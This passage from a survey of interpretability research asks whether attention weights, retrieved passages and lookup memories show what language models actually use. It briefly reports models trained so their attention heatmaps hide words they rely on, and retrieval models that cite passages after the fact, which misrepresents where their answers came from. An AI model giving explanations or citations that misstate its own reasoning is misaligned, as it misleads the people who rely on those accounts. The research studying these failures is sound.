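The experiment strongly encouraged this behaviour, since the first five words of a review rarely show whether it is positive. It doesn't show how often ordinary models, which can attend to every word, do the same. But some designs depend on passing information through the weights. In the SNLI model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier could get information about the second sentence only through them.

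Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. One trains the rest of the model with random attention weights, freezes it, and only then trains the attention layer. Because random weights carry no information about the label, the final layers never learn to read a code. The other remedy gives each training example a weight of

$$\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ the pattern of attention. Examples whose attention pattern already predicts their label then count for less. The team reports that both remedies improved the explanations produced by L2X, a method that selects a fixed number of words to explain another model's prediction.

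### Sparse attention, human guidance and hard selection

Softmax gives every word some weight, so a heatmap doesn't show how much the pale words mattered. Sparse attention pushes most weights to zero or close to it, which leaves only a few highlighted words. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that encouraging sparse weights generally lowered the correlation between attention and other importance measures, even though sparse attention looks easier to interpret.

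Context mixing is a likely reason. A weight of zero on "dull" removes the vector at that position, but the vector at "film" may still carry the same information. Someone reading a sparse heatmap would then rule out a word that the model had used. Neely and colleagues showed that the correlation test is imperfect, so this result is stronger evidence that sparsity doesn't help than that it does harm.

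Another approach trains attention to match the words that people mark as important. Bibal and colleagues report that several groups have found this improves accuracy and produces explanations people can understand. Its effect on faithfulness is less clear. Zhong and colleagues found that it helped a great deal on one collection of sentences, but on another, people liked the heatmaps even though the most influential word was often far down the attention ranking.

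Pruthi and colleagues (2020) used a similar kind of penalty to produce the heatmaps that hid words the models relied on. They trained those models on data where gendered words predicted the label, and penalised attention on those words. Such a penalty applies directly to the attention weights, and a model can satisfy it without changing which words it relies on. Anyone who supervises attention therefore needs to check afterwards that the model depends on the highlighted words.

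Moradi and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to the training of translation models to make their attention weights more faithful. As Bibal and colleagues describe it, the penalty combines three tests of whether the model depends on its weights. The tests set the highest weight to zero, make all the weights equal, or shuffle them. Faithfulness improved by this measure, and so did the translations. But a model trained on a test tends to do well on it, so the result needs confirmation from a different test, preferably one that changes the source sentence.

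Hard selection gives a firmer guarantee. One network selects some of the words and passes only those to a classifier, so unselected words can't influence the classifier directly, just as unselected sentences couldn't affect the last step of the 2014 memory network. Mohankumar and colleagues used a selector of this kind, based on work by Lei and colleagues (2016), to find the sets of words for their attention test. Training rewarded the selector for a confident correct prediction and penalized it for every word it kept. For their ordinary LSTMs, it kept between 16% and 46% of the text on average, and accuracy stayed within 5% of that on whole texts.

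An explanation that keeps a fifth of a film review is still about 40 words long. The selector also reads the entire text, so it could use a shortcut like those Bai and colleagues describe, such as keeping "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Hard selection shows exactly which words the classifier received, but not why the selector, which is another network, chose them.

### Language models built to be interpretable

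The remedies so far repair attention in models that mostly classify short texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, applies training for interpretability to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, but doesn't use attention weights as explanations.

Under the paper's definition, a faithful explanation must predict the effect of an intervention (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for that intervention (validity). The two-word example shows why both are necessary. The contributions of 0.08 and 0.6 exactly predict the effect of removing a word without rescaling, so they satisfy agreement, but they fail validity because the model was never trained on weights that sum to less than one. The raw weights of 0.8 and 0.2 fail agreement because they don't predict any particular change in the score.

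The paper adds three more requirements for calling a model inherently interpretable. The things an explanation refers to must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction. Attention weights easily meet the first requirement but can fail the other two.

Guide Labs changed both the training data and the design of the model. Its system, Atlas, labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to details of tone. Just before the output, the model passes its internal vector through a layer that represents these concepts. The score for each possible output token $y$ is then an exact sum:

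$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't explain. Extra training terms push each concept to match its labels and keep the unexplained part from taking over. Because the concepts are part of the computation, a user can also strengthen or suppress one to change what the model writes.

Steerling-8B uses a form of leave-one-out for the input, masking a word and measuring the change in the output. The main objection to ordinary deletion is that the model may be reacting to a strange sentence. Masking avoids this problem because Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. Like other leave-one-out measures, masking can still miss words that repeat the same evidence.

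The model can also retrieve training texts that it represents similarly to its output. The team describes this as similarity and does not claim that those texts caused the output.

Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant as the models grew. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and used them for more of the output. Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, has an average benchmark score within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that interpretable language models need not be much weaker, at least at this size.

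The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation, as in RETAIN. It can show that a medical concept raised a word's score, but not how the transformer layers below computed that concept. Guide Labs states that its guarantee applies to particular questions about a model and does not make every part of the model understandable.

Concept labels can also be incomplete, like the word labels in a heatmap. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The numbers would correctly predict the effect of suppressing the concept, but a reader who trusted the label would think only sport was involved.

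## What do attention weights show about current language models?

Most of the evidence on attention weights comes from classifiers with a single attention layer. Current language models are mostly transformers with hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so a reader must first choose which heatmap to look at. Some researchers have tried to combine all the weights into one score per word. Others have worked out what particular heads do, which takes experiments much like those used to study units in recurrent networks.

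### Many heads and one running vector

A transformer language model keeps a vector for every token in the text. At first this vector represents little more than the token itself, and then every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that the heads in a layer work independently and that each adds its own output. Leaving out some rescaling, an attention layer replaces the vector $r_i$ at position $i$ with

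$$r_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W^h r_j$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$, and the matrix $W^h$ determines what the head copies from there. The sum stops at $i$ because the model predicts each token only from earlier ones. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own result. These networks have no attention weights, yet they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

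A heatmap shows the weights of one head at one position. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 in all, and computes about 256 million attention weights for a 1,000-token text. With so many to choose from, it isn't hard to find a heatmap that looks sensible.

The vectors in the upper layers have also been through all the layers below, so a high weight on "film" may bring in information about "dull", as it could in a recurrent encoder. Context mixing can even determine where a head attends. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processing a text about a trip to Zambia. At the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word "a" doesn't itself explain this weight. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to its position from the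 name of a Zambian charity, and the later head seems to respond when one place doesn't fit with another. When the team changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though, since the median weight for 51 other African countries was only 0.27.

### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Much of the weight then goes to the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. Xiao and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" for this.

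Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across an attention sink while measuring how attention falls with distance. They averaged the weights over all layers and heads of several small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a token 95 positions back received about 13% as much weight as a token five positions back. A token exactly 100 positions back received 367% as much, because it was at the start of the text. They left that distance out of their analysis.

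A sink can receive most of a head's weight and still contribute very little if $W^h$ maps its vector to a short one. Elhage and colleagues found that some heads attend to the first token when no other token matches, and then add almost nothing. They therefore display each weight multiplied by the length of the vector it applies to, much like norm-weighted attention. Without such a correction, an average over all heads can make the first token look like the most important in the text.

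### Combining heads and layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two early ways of combining the layers, attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get one table of weights, $A_\ell$. It then adds the identity matrix $I$, to account for what each position keeps of its own vector, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,\cdots\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A_2 + I)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

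Suppose that "slow" puts a weight of 0.8 on "dull" in the first layer and "film" puts 0.6 on "slow" in the second. Halving these gives 0.4 and 0.3, so the path from "dull" through "slow" to "film" adds their product, 0.12, to the score of "dull". Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities, so the same path could carry 0.3, the smaller of the two halved weights.

Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that rollout assumes information is neither lost nor created between layers. The algebra of Elhage and colleagues shows that this assumption can fail, because when one head passes on what another has copied, the heads' matrices multiply as well as their attention weights. If the second head's matrix does not read what the first head wrote, no information passes along the path, but rollout still counts it as 0.12.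 Rollout also omits the feed-forward networks and weights all heads equally.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, dropped the last of these assumptions. Their method, AT2, scores how much each source influenced an answer, where a source is a token or sentence that the model could draw on. The score of source $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{\alpha}^{\,\ell h}_i$$

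where $\bar{\alpha}^{\,\ell h}_i$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned number that says how far to rely on that head.

To learn these numbers, the team took 2,000 examples and blocked all attention to a random half of the source tokens, 32 times for each example. Each time, they measured the probability that the model would still give its original answer. They then fitted the numbers to predict these probabilities. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

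In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, used an article to answer a question about the length of a player's field goals. One head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's answer. Two other heads put high weights on parts of the article that seemed unrelated. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 identified the relevant tokens.

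Tests of AT2 covered three models, including a reasoning model whose written reasoning counted as a source. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources. AT2 did better than gradients and plain averaging, and about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer, which needed at least 32 extra runs each time. Head coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself, so a head's usefulness seems fairly stable across tasks.

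Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved the model's answers on HotpotQA, where a question needs two passages and most of the others are distractors. Selecting passages by average attention improved the answers less. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the removal measure that AT2 learned from.

Attention weights in current models carry information about which sources matter, but researchers needed removal experiments to find out which heads to trust. The method is also inherently limited because each head has the same coefficient in every text. One coefficient is unlikely to suit a head with several unrelated functions, such as one that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That head attends from one line break to the previous one, from "ability" to "interpret" when the model has split "interpretability" in two, and from "776" to "1" in the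 year 1776.

Walker and Ewetz address a different problem. A model that reasons in writing may use a fact from the prompt in its first sentence and then rely on that sentence for its final answer. Direct scores between the answer and the prompt would miss the connection. Their method, CAGE, links each piece of generated text to everything before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the links so that they sum to one. It then adds up the products along every path back to the prompt:

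$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

$A$ is the table of links. The calculation resembles rollout, but its steps run from one piece of text to the next instead of from layer to layer. The links can come from any importance measure. Walker and Ewetz tried five, including the product of integrated gradients and attention, summed over all heads and layers.

To test the scores, they replaced the prompt's sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better. All the scores in the table use the graph. MorehopQA requires several steps of reasoning over long texts, Facts asks the model to repeat some of the facts in its prompt, and Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences added.

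| Dataset and model | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients × attention | Replacing single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.412 | 0.418 | 0.307 |
| MorehopQA, Qwen 3 8B | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| Facts, Llama 3 8B | 0.290 | 0.293 | 0.227 |
| Facts, Qwen 3 8B | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.159 |
| Math, Llama 3 8B | 0.412 | 0.409 | 0.221 |
| Math, Qwen 3 8B | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.154 |

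In the paper's main results, adding the graph improved the scores in all 80 comparisons that used this kind of test. A separate check measured how many relevant sentences in the Math problems received a fair share of the total score, and the graph did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This is good evidence that explanations should follow the intermediate text. But multiplying by attention made integrated gradients slightly worse in five of these six rows, whereas combining attention with gradients had often given the best results in the older classifiers.

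Replacing single sentences did best of the three, but the test favours it because both use the same kind of replacement. The attention scores were also at a disadvantage because they were summed over all heads, the crude method that failed for Phi-3.5-mini. Walker and Ewetz did not compare their results with AT2.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues studied the heads one at a time instead of combining them. Each head's query and key matrices determine where it reads, and the matrix $W^h$ determines what it copies. A heatmap shows only where the head reads.

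In a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, each attention head can be written out as two tables of tokens. One table shows how strongly the head attends from each token to each other token. The other shows which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. A heatmap of attention weights is a fair guide to a head that mostly copies, meaning that attending to a word makes the same word more likely to come next. In one model of this type, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied.

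The split also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", to help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The information it copies depends only on "keep", so it must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places, which makes errors like "keep in bay" more likely. The attention heatmap would look the same for the right phrase and the wrong one.

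With two layers, heads can work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the simplest version, a head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next, so the vector at "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Sally" and makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

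Elhage and colleagues call this an "object lesson" in what attention patterns can and can't show. The induction head's weight on "Sally" correctly shows where the prediction came from, but not why the head attended there. The early head that made this possible has an unremarkable heatmap in which every token attends to the one before. Gradients may not reveal the connection either. When an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the softmax is saturated, so the first "Aunt" gets little credit even though the match depends on it.

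In larger models, induction heads can match tokens that are not identical. Luger and colleagues found one that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and makes a line break more likely. It differs from an ordinary induction head only in how it chooses where to attend, and it copies in the same way.

### What happens without induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They use the term to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They measured it as the difference in prediction loss between the 500th token and the 50th.

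"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and removed individual attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as most of the in-context learning appeared. When a change to the architecture shifted the point at which these heads formed, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. In small models, removing the heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper describes its evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

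A later study of larger models, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), set the output of all induction heads to zero while the models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Doing this to the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so the drop was not just due to the number of heads affected.

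In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to the level of guessing. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples in the prompt. They also blocked only the attention links that an induction head uses, which tests the weights more directly than removing the whole head.

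*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) argues, however, that in-context learning depends mainly on function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, rather than on induction heads. Few heads belong to both groups, but function vector heads also tend to score fairly high as induction heads. When the study removed one group, it therefore kept the top heads of the other. Otherwise, the experiment might have removed some function vector heads along with the induction heads and attributed their effect to the induction heads.

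### Different attention patterns for the same task

Researchers understand induction heads because they tested what the heads copy and what happens without them. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that attention patterns alone may reveal nothing about how a transformer solves a task. The paper studied bracket matching, where a model must continue "([]" with a round closing bracket, not a square one. The obvious method is to attend to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier work had found heads that do this.

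Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task for texts of any length while giving every earlier bracket the same weight. Roughly, the vectors for each matched pair cancel out in the average, leaving a representation of the unmatched brackets, and the feed-forward network can pick out the last of them. The heatmap would be uniformly grey even though the model solves the task perfectly.

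To check whether ordinary training favours the readable solution, they then trained small two-layer models, with one head per layer, that differed only in their random starting numbers. All the models predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on texts like those in training. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. So the models had learned very different patterns, most of which did not single out the last unmatched bracket.

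Earlier proofs that attention weights are not unique showed that different weights can leave a single model's output unchanged. Here the models are trained separately, and their weights differ possibly because they solve the task in different ways, so faithful accounts of them could also differ. But one can't tell from an even pattern of weights which method a model uses.

The result has limits. When the team fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so a model's design can make its patterns much more predictable. The trained models also did far worse on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training, which suggests they had not learned a fully general method. Wen and colleagues also accept that their proof doesn't count against research that examines how the parts of a model work together.

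### Why a head attends where it does

An induction head's weight on "Sally" raises the question of why it attended to "Sally" and not some other word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to answer it for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a separate network to describe the running vector as a sum of features. A feature is a direction that researchers label by looking at the texts where it is active, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because the score before softmax comes from multiplying a query by a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

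$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b s_a(i)\, s_b(j)\; f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b$$

Here $s_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, $f_a$ is its direction, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which features made the head attend from position $i$ to position $j$.

For the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the relevant heads responded to names in general and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. The team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead. The team had to change so many heads partly because other heads seem to take over when some stop attending. When the team held the attention of the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.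 Removing one head at a time could therefore make each look unimportant.

A high attention weight on a word may show little by itself about how that word affects the answer. For example, when asked whether a banana is yellow, yes or no, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. "Banana" can therefore get a high weight in both cases, but it supports "Yes" in the first set of heads and "No" in the second. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads, shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

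These are strong tests because the team changed the supposed reason for the attention and saw both the weights and the answer change. But they cover only a handful of prompts. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the team showed that heads attended to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature, but could not fully explain how the model had computed that feature. The method also explains each score separately, while the final weights depend on how all the scores compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to split the scores into readable parts, and notes that researchers still lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

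Luger and colleagues have since shown that a head is easy to misread. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all five were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own. Anyone who assumed that high weights mark related words would wrongly conclude that the foreign city was the one most closely related to the country. Even so, this pattern accounted for only some of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. The head that links "776" to "1" also turned out to attend strongly only for years up to 1986, which had not been apparent from its heatmaps or features.

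### Shifting attention to see what changes

Dangal and Shakya intervened on a much broader scale. Function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, might help a model carry information across a sentence. If attention to these tokens matters, increasing it should help. To test this, they added a constant to the score of every such token before softmax, in all layers and heads of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models.

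At the largest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in relative terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT, it raised performance by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lowered it by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it.

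The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The description of the experiment also doesn't define the outcome it scores, and the degradation formula given earlier in the paper is itself based on attention weights. The intervention also treats all heads alike. Heads do such different things that a small change to all of them may have no effect, even if some are essential, as the experiments on induction heads suggest.

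In a second test, the models had to recall one of four invented names. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the right name above the other three 84.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. OPT's average attention had fallen by 82% at that distance and Llama's by 90%, so the model that kept more of its attention did better. This is what one would predict from attention, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Their view has more support within OPT, whose success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while its average attention fell steeply. However, greater distances also put more space between the competing facts, which may have made the task easier.

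They also found that adding a comma at a likely clause boundary harmed later predictions less than adding a random word. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the comma lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the random word lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a new comma gives the model another position to gather information, whereas extra attention to an existing comma adds nothing to what its vector contains. This is plausible, though the random words also went into random places, where they were more likely to break up a phrase.

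If Dangal and Shakya are right, the vectors of tokens that have received little attention may still hold information that the model needs later. Software that discards these tokens to save memory could then lose that information. Dangal and Shakya recommend comparing such software with methods that take the vectors into account, but they have not yet done so.

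## Do the external memories of current models show what the models used?

A transformer's attention weights apply to running vectors, which people can't read without special tools. Many current models also draw on memories outside those vectors, such as retrieved documents, tables of learned entries, or reasoning they write out before answering. Documents and written reasoning are in ordinary language, and a table lookup at least leaves a record of which entries the model fetched. But a model can ignore a memory that people can easily read, as Ruggeri and colleagues found with their contract classifiers. Each kind of memory therefore needs a test of whether its contents affected the answer.

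### Retrieved passages and citations

A retrieval model searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds the best few to its input. The passages keep their original words, like the sentences in a memory network, and the model reads them by attention. Guu and colleagues introduced REALM, an early system of this kind, in 2020 and presented it as a more interpretable way to capture knowledge than storing it all in the model's parameters. Newer systems also cite the passage that each statement in an answer supposedly came from.

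Such a citation can be correct without being faithful. A model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its own parameters and then cite whichever retrieved passage agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it. Most evaluations check only whether the passage supports the statement.

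To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it five Wikipedia passages per question and picked a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added the phrase, without any context, to a different passage and asked the question again. A model that cites passages for their content should ignore the addition. Among answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

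The last figure is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited that passage again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added the missing comparison, a run without the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, this run is identical to the original one, so the model never cites the passage for that statement, and any citation after planting must be due to the planted words. The table gives the percentage of statements whose citation moved to a passage with four planted words.

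| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The last three models are search agents that other groups trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. This training did not measurably make their citations more faithful. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

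These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. Even with nothing planted, 60% to 74% of answers repeated the four chosen words. If answers repeat them about as often after planting, counting only those answers would raise the 14% rate to between 19% and 23%. Most of the gap must therefore come from the models, the choice of phrase or other details of the set-up.

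Neither test measures how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model that ignores the planted words may still have answered from its own parameters and then cited the right passage. When the planted words do change the citation, we learn that the model chose it by matching words, but not where the answer came from. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, Qwen2.5-7B named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead. The new citation is poor but not absurd, because the summary already mentioned the Joker and the added words brought it close to stating the answer.

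A more direct test would be to change the relevant information in the cited passage and check whether the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for faithful citation but did not test it. Comparing a model's own citations with the source scores of Cohen-Wang and colleagues would also help show how often the model cites the passages it used.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

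Transformers also store knowledge in their parameters, much of it probably in the feed-forward networks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) observes that the formula for these networks is almost the same as for one read from a memory network:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the running vector at one position, and each slot $i$ has a learned key $k_i$ and a learned value $v_i$. The function $f$ turns the match between $x$ and the key into a coefficient, which sets how much of the value the network adds. In a memory network $f$ is softmax, which makes the coefficients sum to one, but here they don't have to. A layer typically has four times as many slots as $x$ has numbers, so a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers has 16,384 slots per layer.

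The paper conjectured that each key detects certain patterns in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. Later research identified "knowledge neurons" that store particular facts and traced the recall of facts to certain feed-forward layers, according to the review in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds the slots nearly as interpretable as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's vectors into readable parts.

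However, the slots have no labels. To name one, a researcher has to collect texts that activate its key and guess what they have in common. The guess can be wrong, as it can for single units in a recurrent network.

### Lookup tables

Newer lookup memories make it easier to see which entries a model reads. Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, designed Engram, which looks up entries at each position using the last two tokens and the last three. A fixed formula called a hash function converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so anyone can work them out before the model runs.

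The model turns the rows it fetches into a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the key with the running vector $h$ to compute a gate:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{h} \cdot \hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The hats mark rescaled vectors, $d$ is the number of entries in each, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model makes a small further adjustment to the memory's contribution, $\alpha v$, and then adds it to the running vector. The gate resembles an attention weight on a single item, but there is no softmax, so it can be close to zero when the memory doesn't fit the context, and the model doesn't need an attention sink.

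In heatmaps of these gates, the dark tokens complete familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the model computes eight gates for every token, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some follow no interpretable pattern. They displayed the gates that corresponded best to recognisable phrases, so the heatmaps are not typical.

Switching the memory off gives much better evidence that the model uses it. Suppressing Engram's output left the model with only 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. The model never ran without its memory in training, so the disruption itself may have caused some of the loss. But general disruption should have caused a larger loss in reading comprehension.

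DeepSeek has since built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the tables take up 40% of the stored model. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that zeroing these tables lowered accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, from about 52% to 16%. The answers were still well formed but gave the wrong facts.

Chen and colleagues also provide evidence about the gates, although their aim was to save memory. They stored a coarse version of every row and read a more precise version only for some lookups. Choosing those lookups by a score that combines the gate with the size of the row made the models more accurate on PopQA questions than choosing them at random, by how common the row was, or by the row's average gate. This held in all 36 comparisons, across two models. The gates therefore help show where precise memory contents matter, at least on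 average. This is stronger support than attention weights usually have, because the experiment changed what the model read and then measured its answers.

The gate also has to be measured in the particular sentence. One row that the model reads for "a good" had a gate energy (the sum of its squared gates) about 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A list of fetched rows would include this row for both phrases, but the row contributed far more in the first.

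However, gates don't show what the memory contributes. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly answers Anthony Burgess, and its gates are highest on the title. With only the coarse tables, it answers Ellen Gilchrist. But gates computed from the coarse tables correlate with the originals at 0.989 or higher in every memory layer, so a heatmap of the gates would look nearly identical for the right and wrong answers. In a separate test, using coarse rows for the gates alone did not lower PopQA accuracy, while using them for the values alone lowered it by 4 points.

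### Can people name single entries?

Engram assigns rows to sequences of tokens, not to facts. The model fetches the row for "of Alex" wherever those words appear, whatever the text says about Alex. Unrelated sequences can also share a row, because there are far more possible sequences than rows. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each memory layer fetches 24 rows of 256 numbers at every position, so a single lookup combines many entries.

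Changing the rows of a model's memory can nevertheless change what the model states. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first finds a change in the memory's output that makes the model predict a new fact across several phrasings. It then calculates how to change the rows to produce this output, while discouraging large changes to rows that many other texts use. On CounterFact, a set of artificial changes to known facts, 99.5% of the edits succeeded, as did 97.0% of tests with new phrasings. The score for leaving other facts alone fell from 86.8% before editing to 85.2%.

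These results show that the rows can control which fact the model states, but not that the original fact was in the edited rows. A strong enough change could override knowledge stored elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning also succeeded on 94.9% of the same edits, though it did much worse on new phrasings (63.6%). The tests that switch the memory off are better evidence of where facts are stored, but they remove every row at once.

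A row is easier to explain when someone has written a fact into it. *User as Engram* (2026) stores personal facts about a user this way and can measure which rows hold a fact, what those rows contribute and how far the gate opens. These rows are readable because there is a record of what people put into them, as with the sentences in a memory network. This doesn't make the rows that a model learned from its training text any easier to explain.

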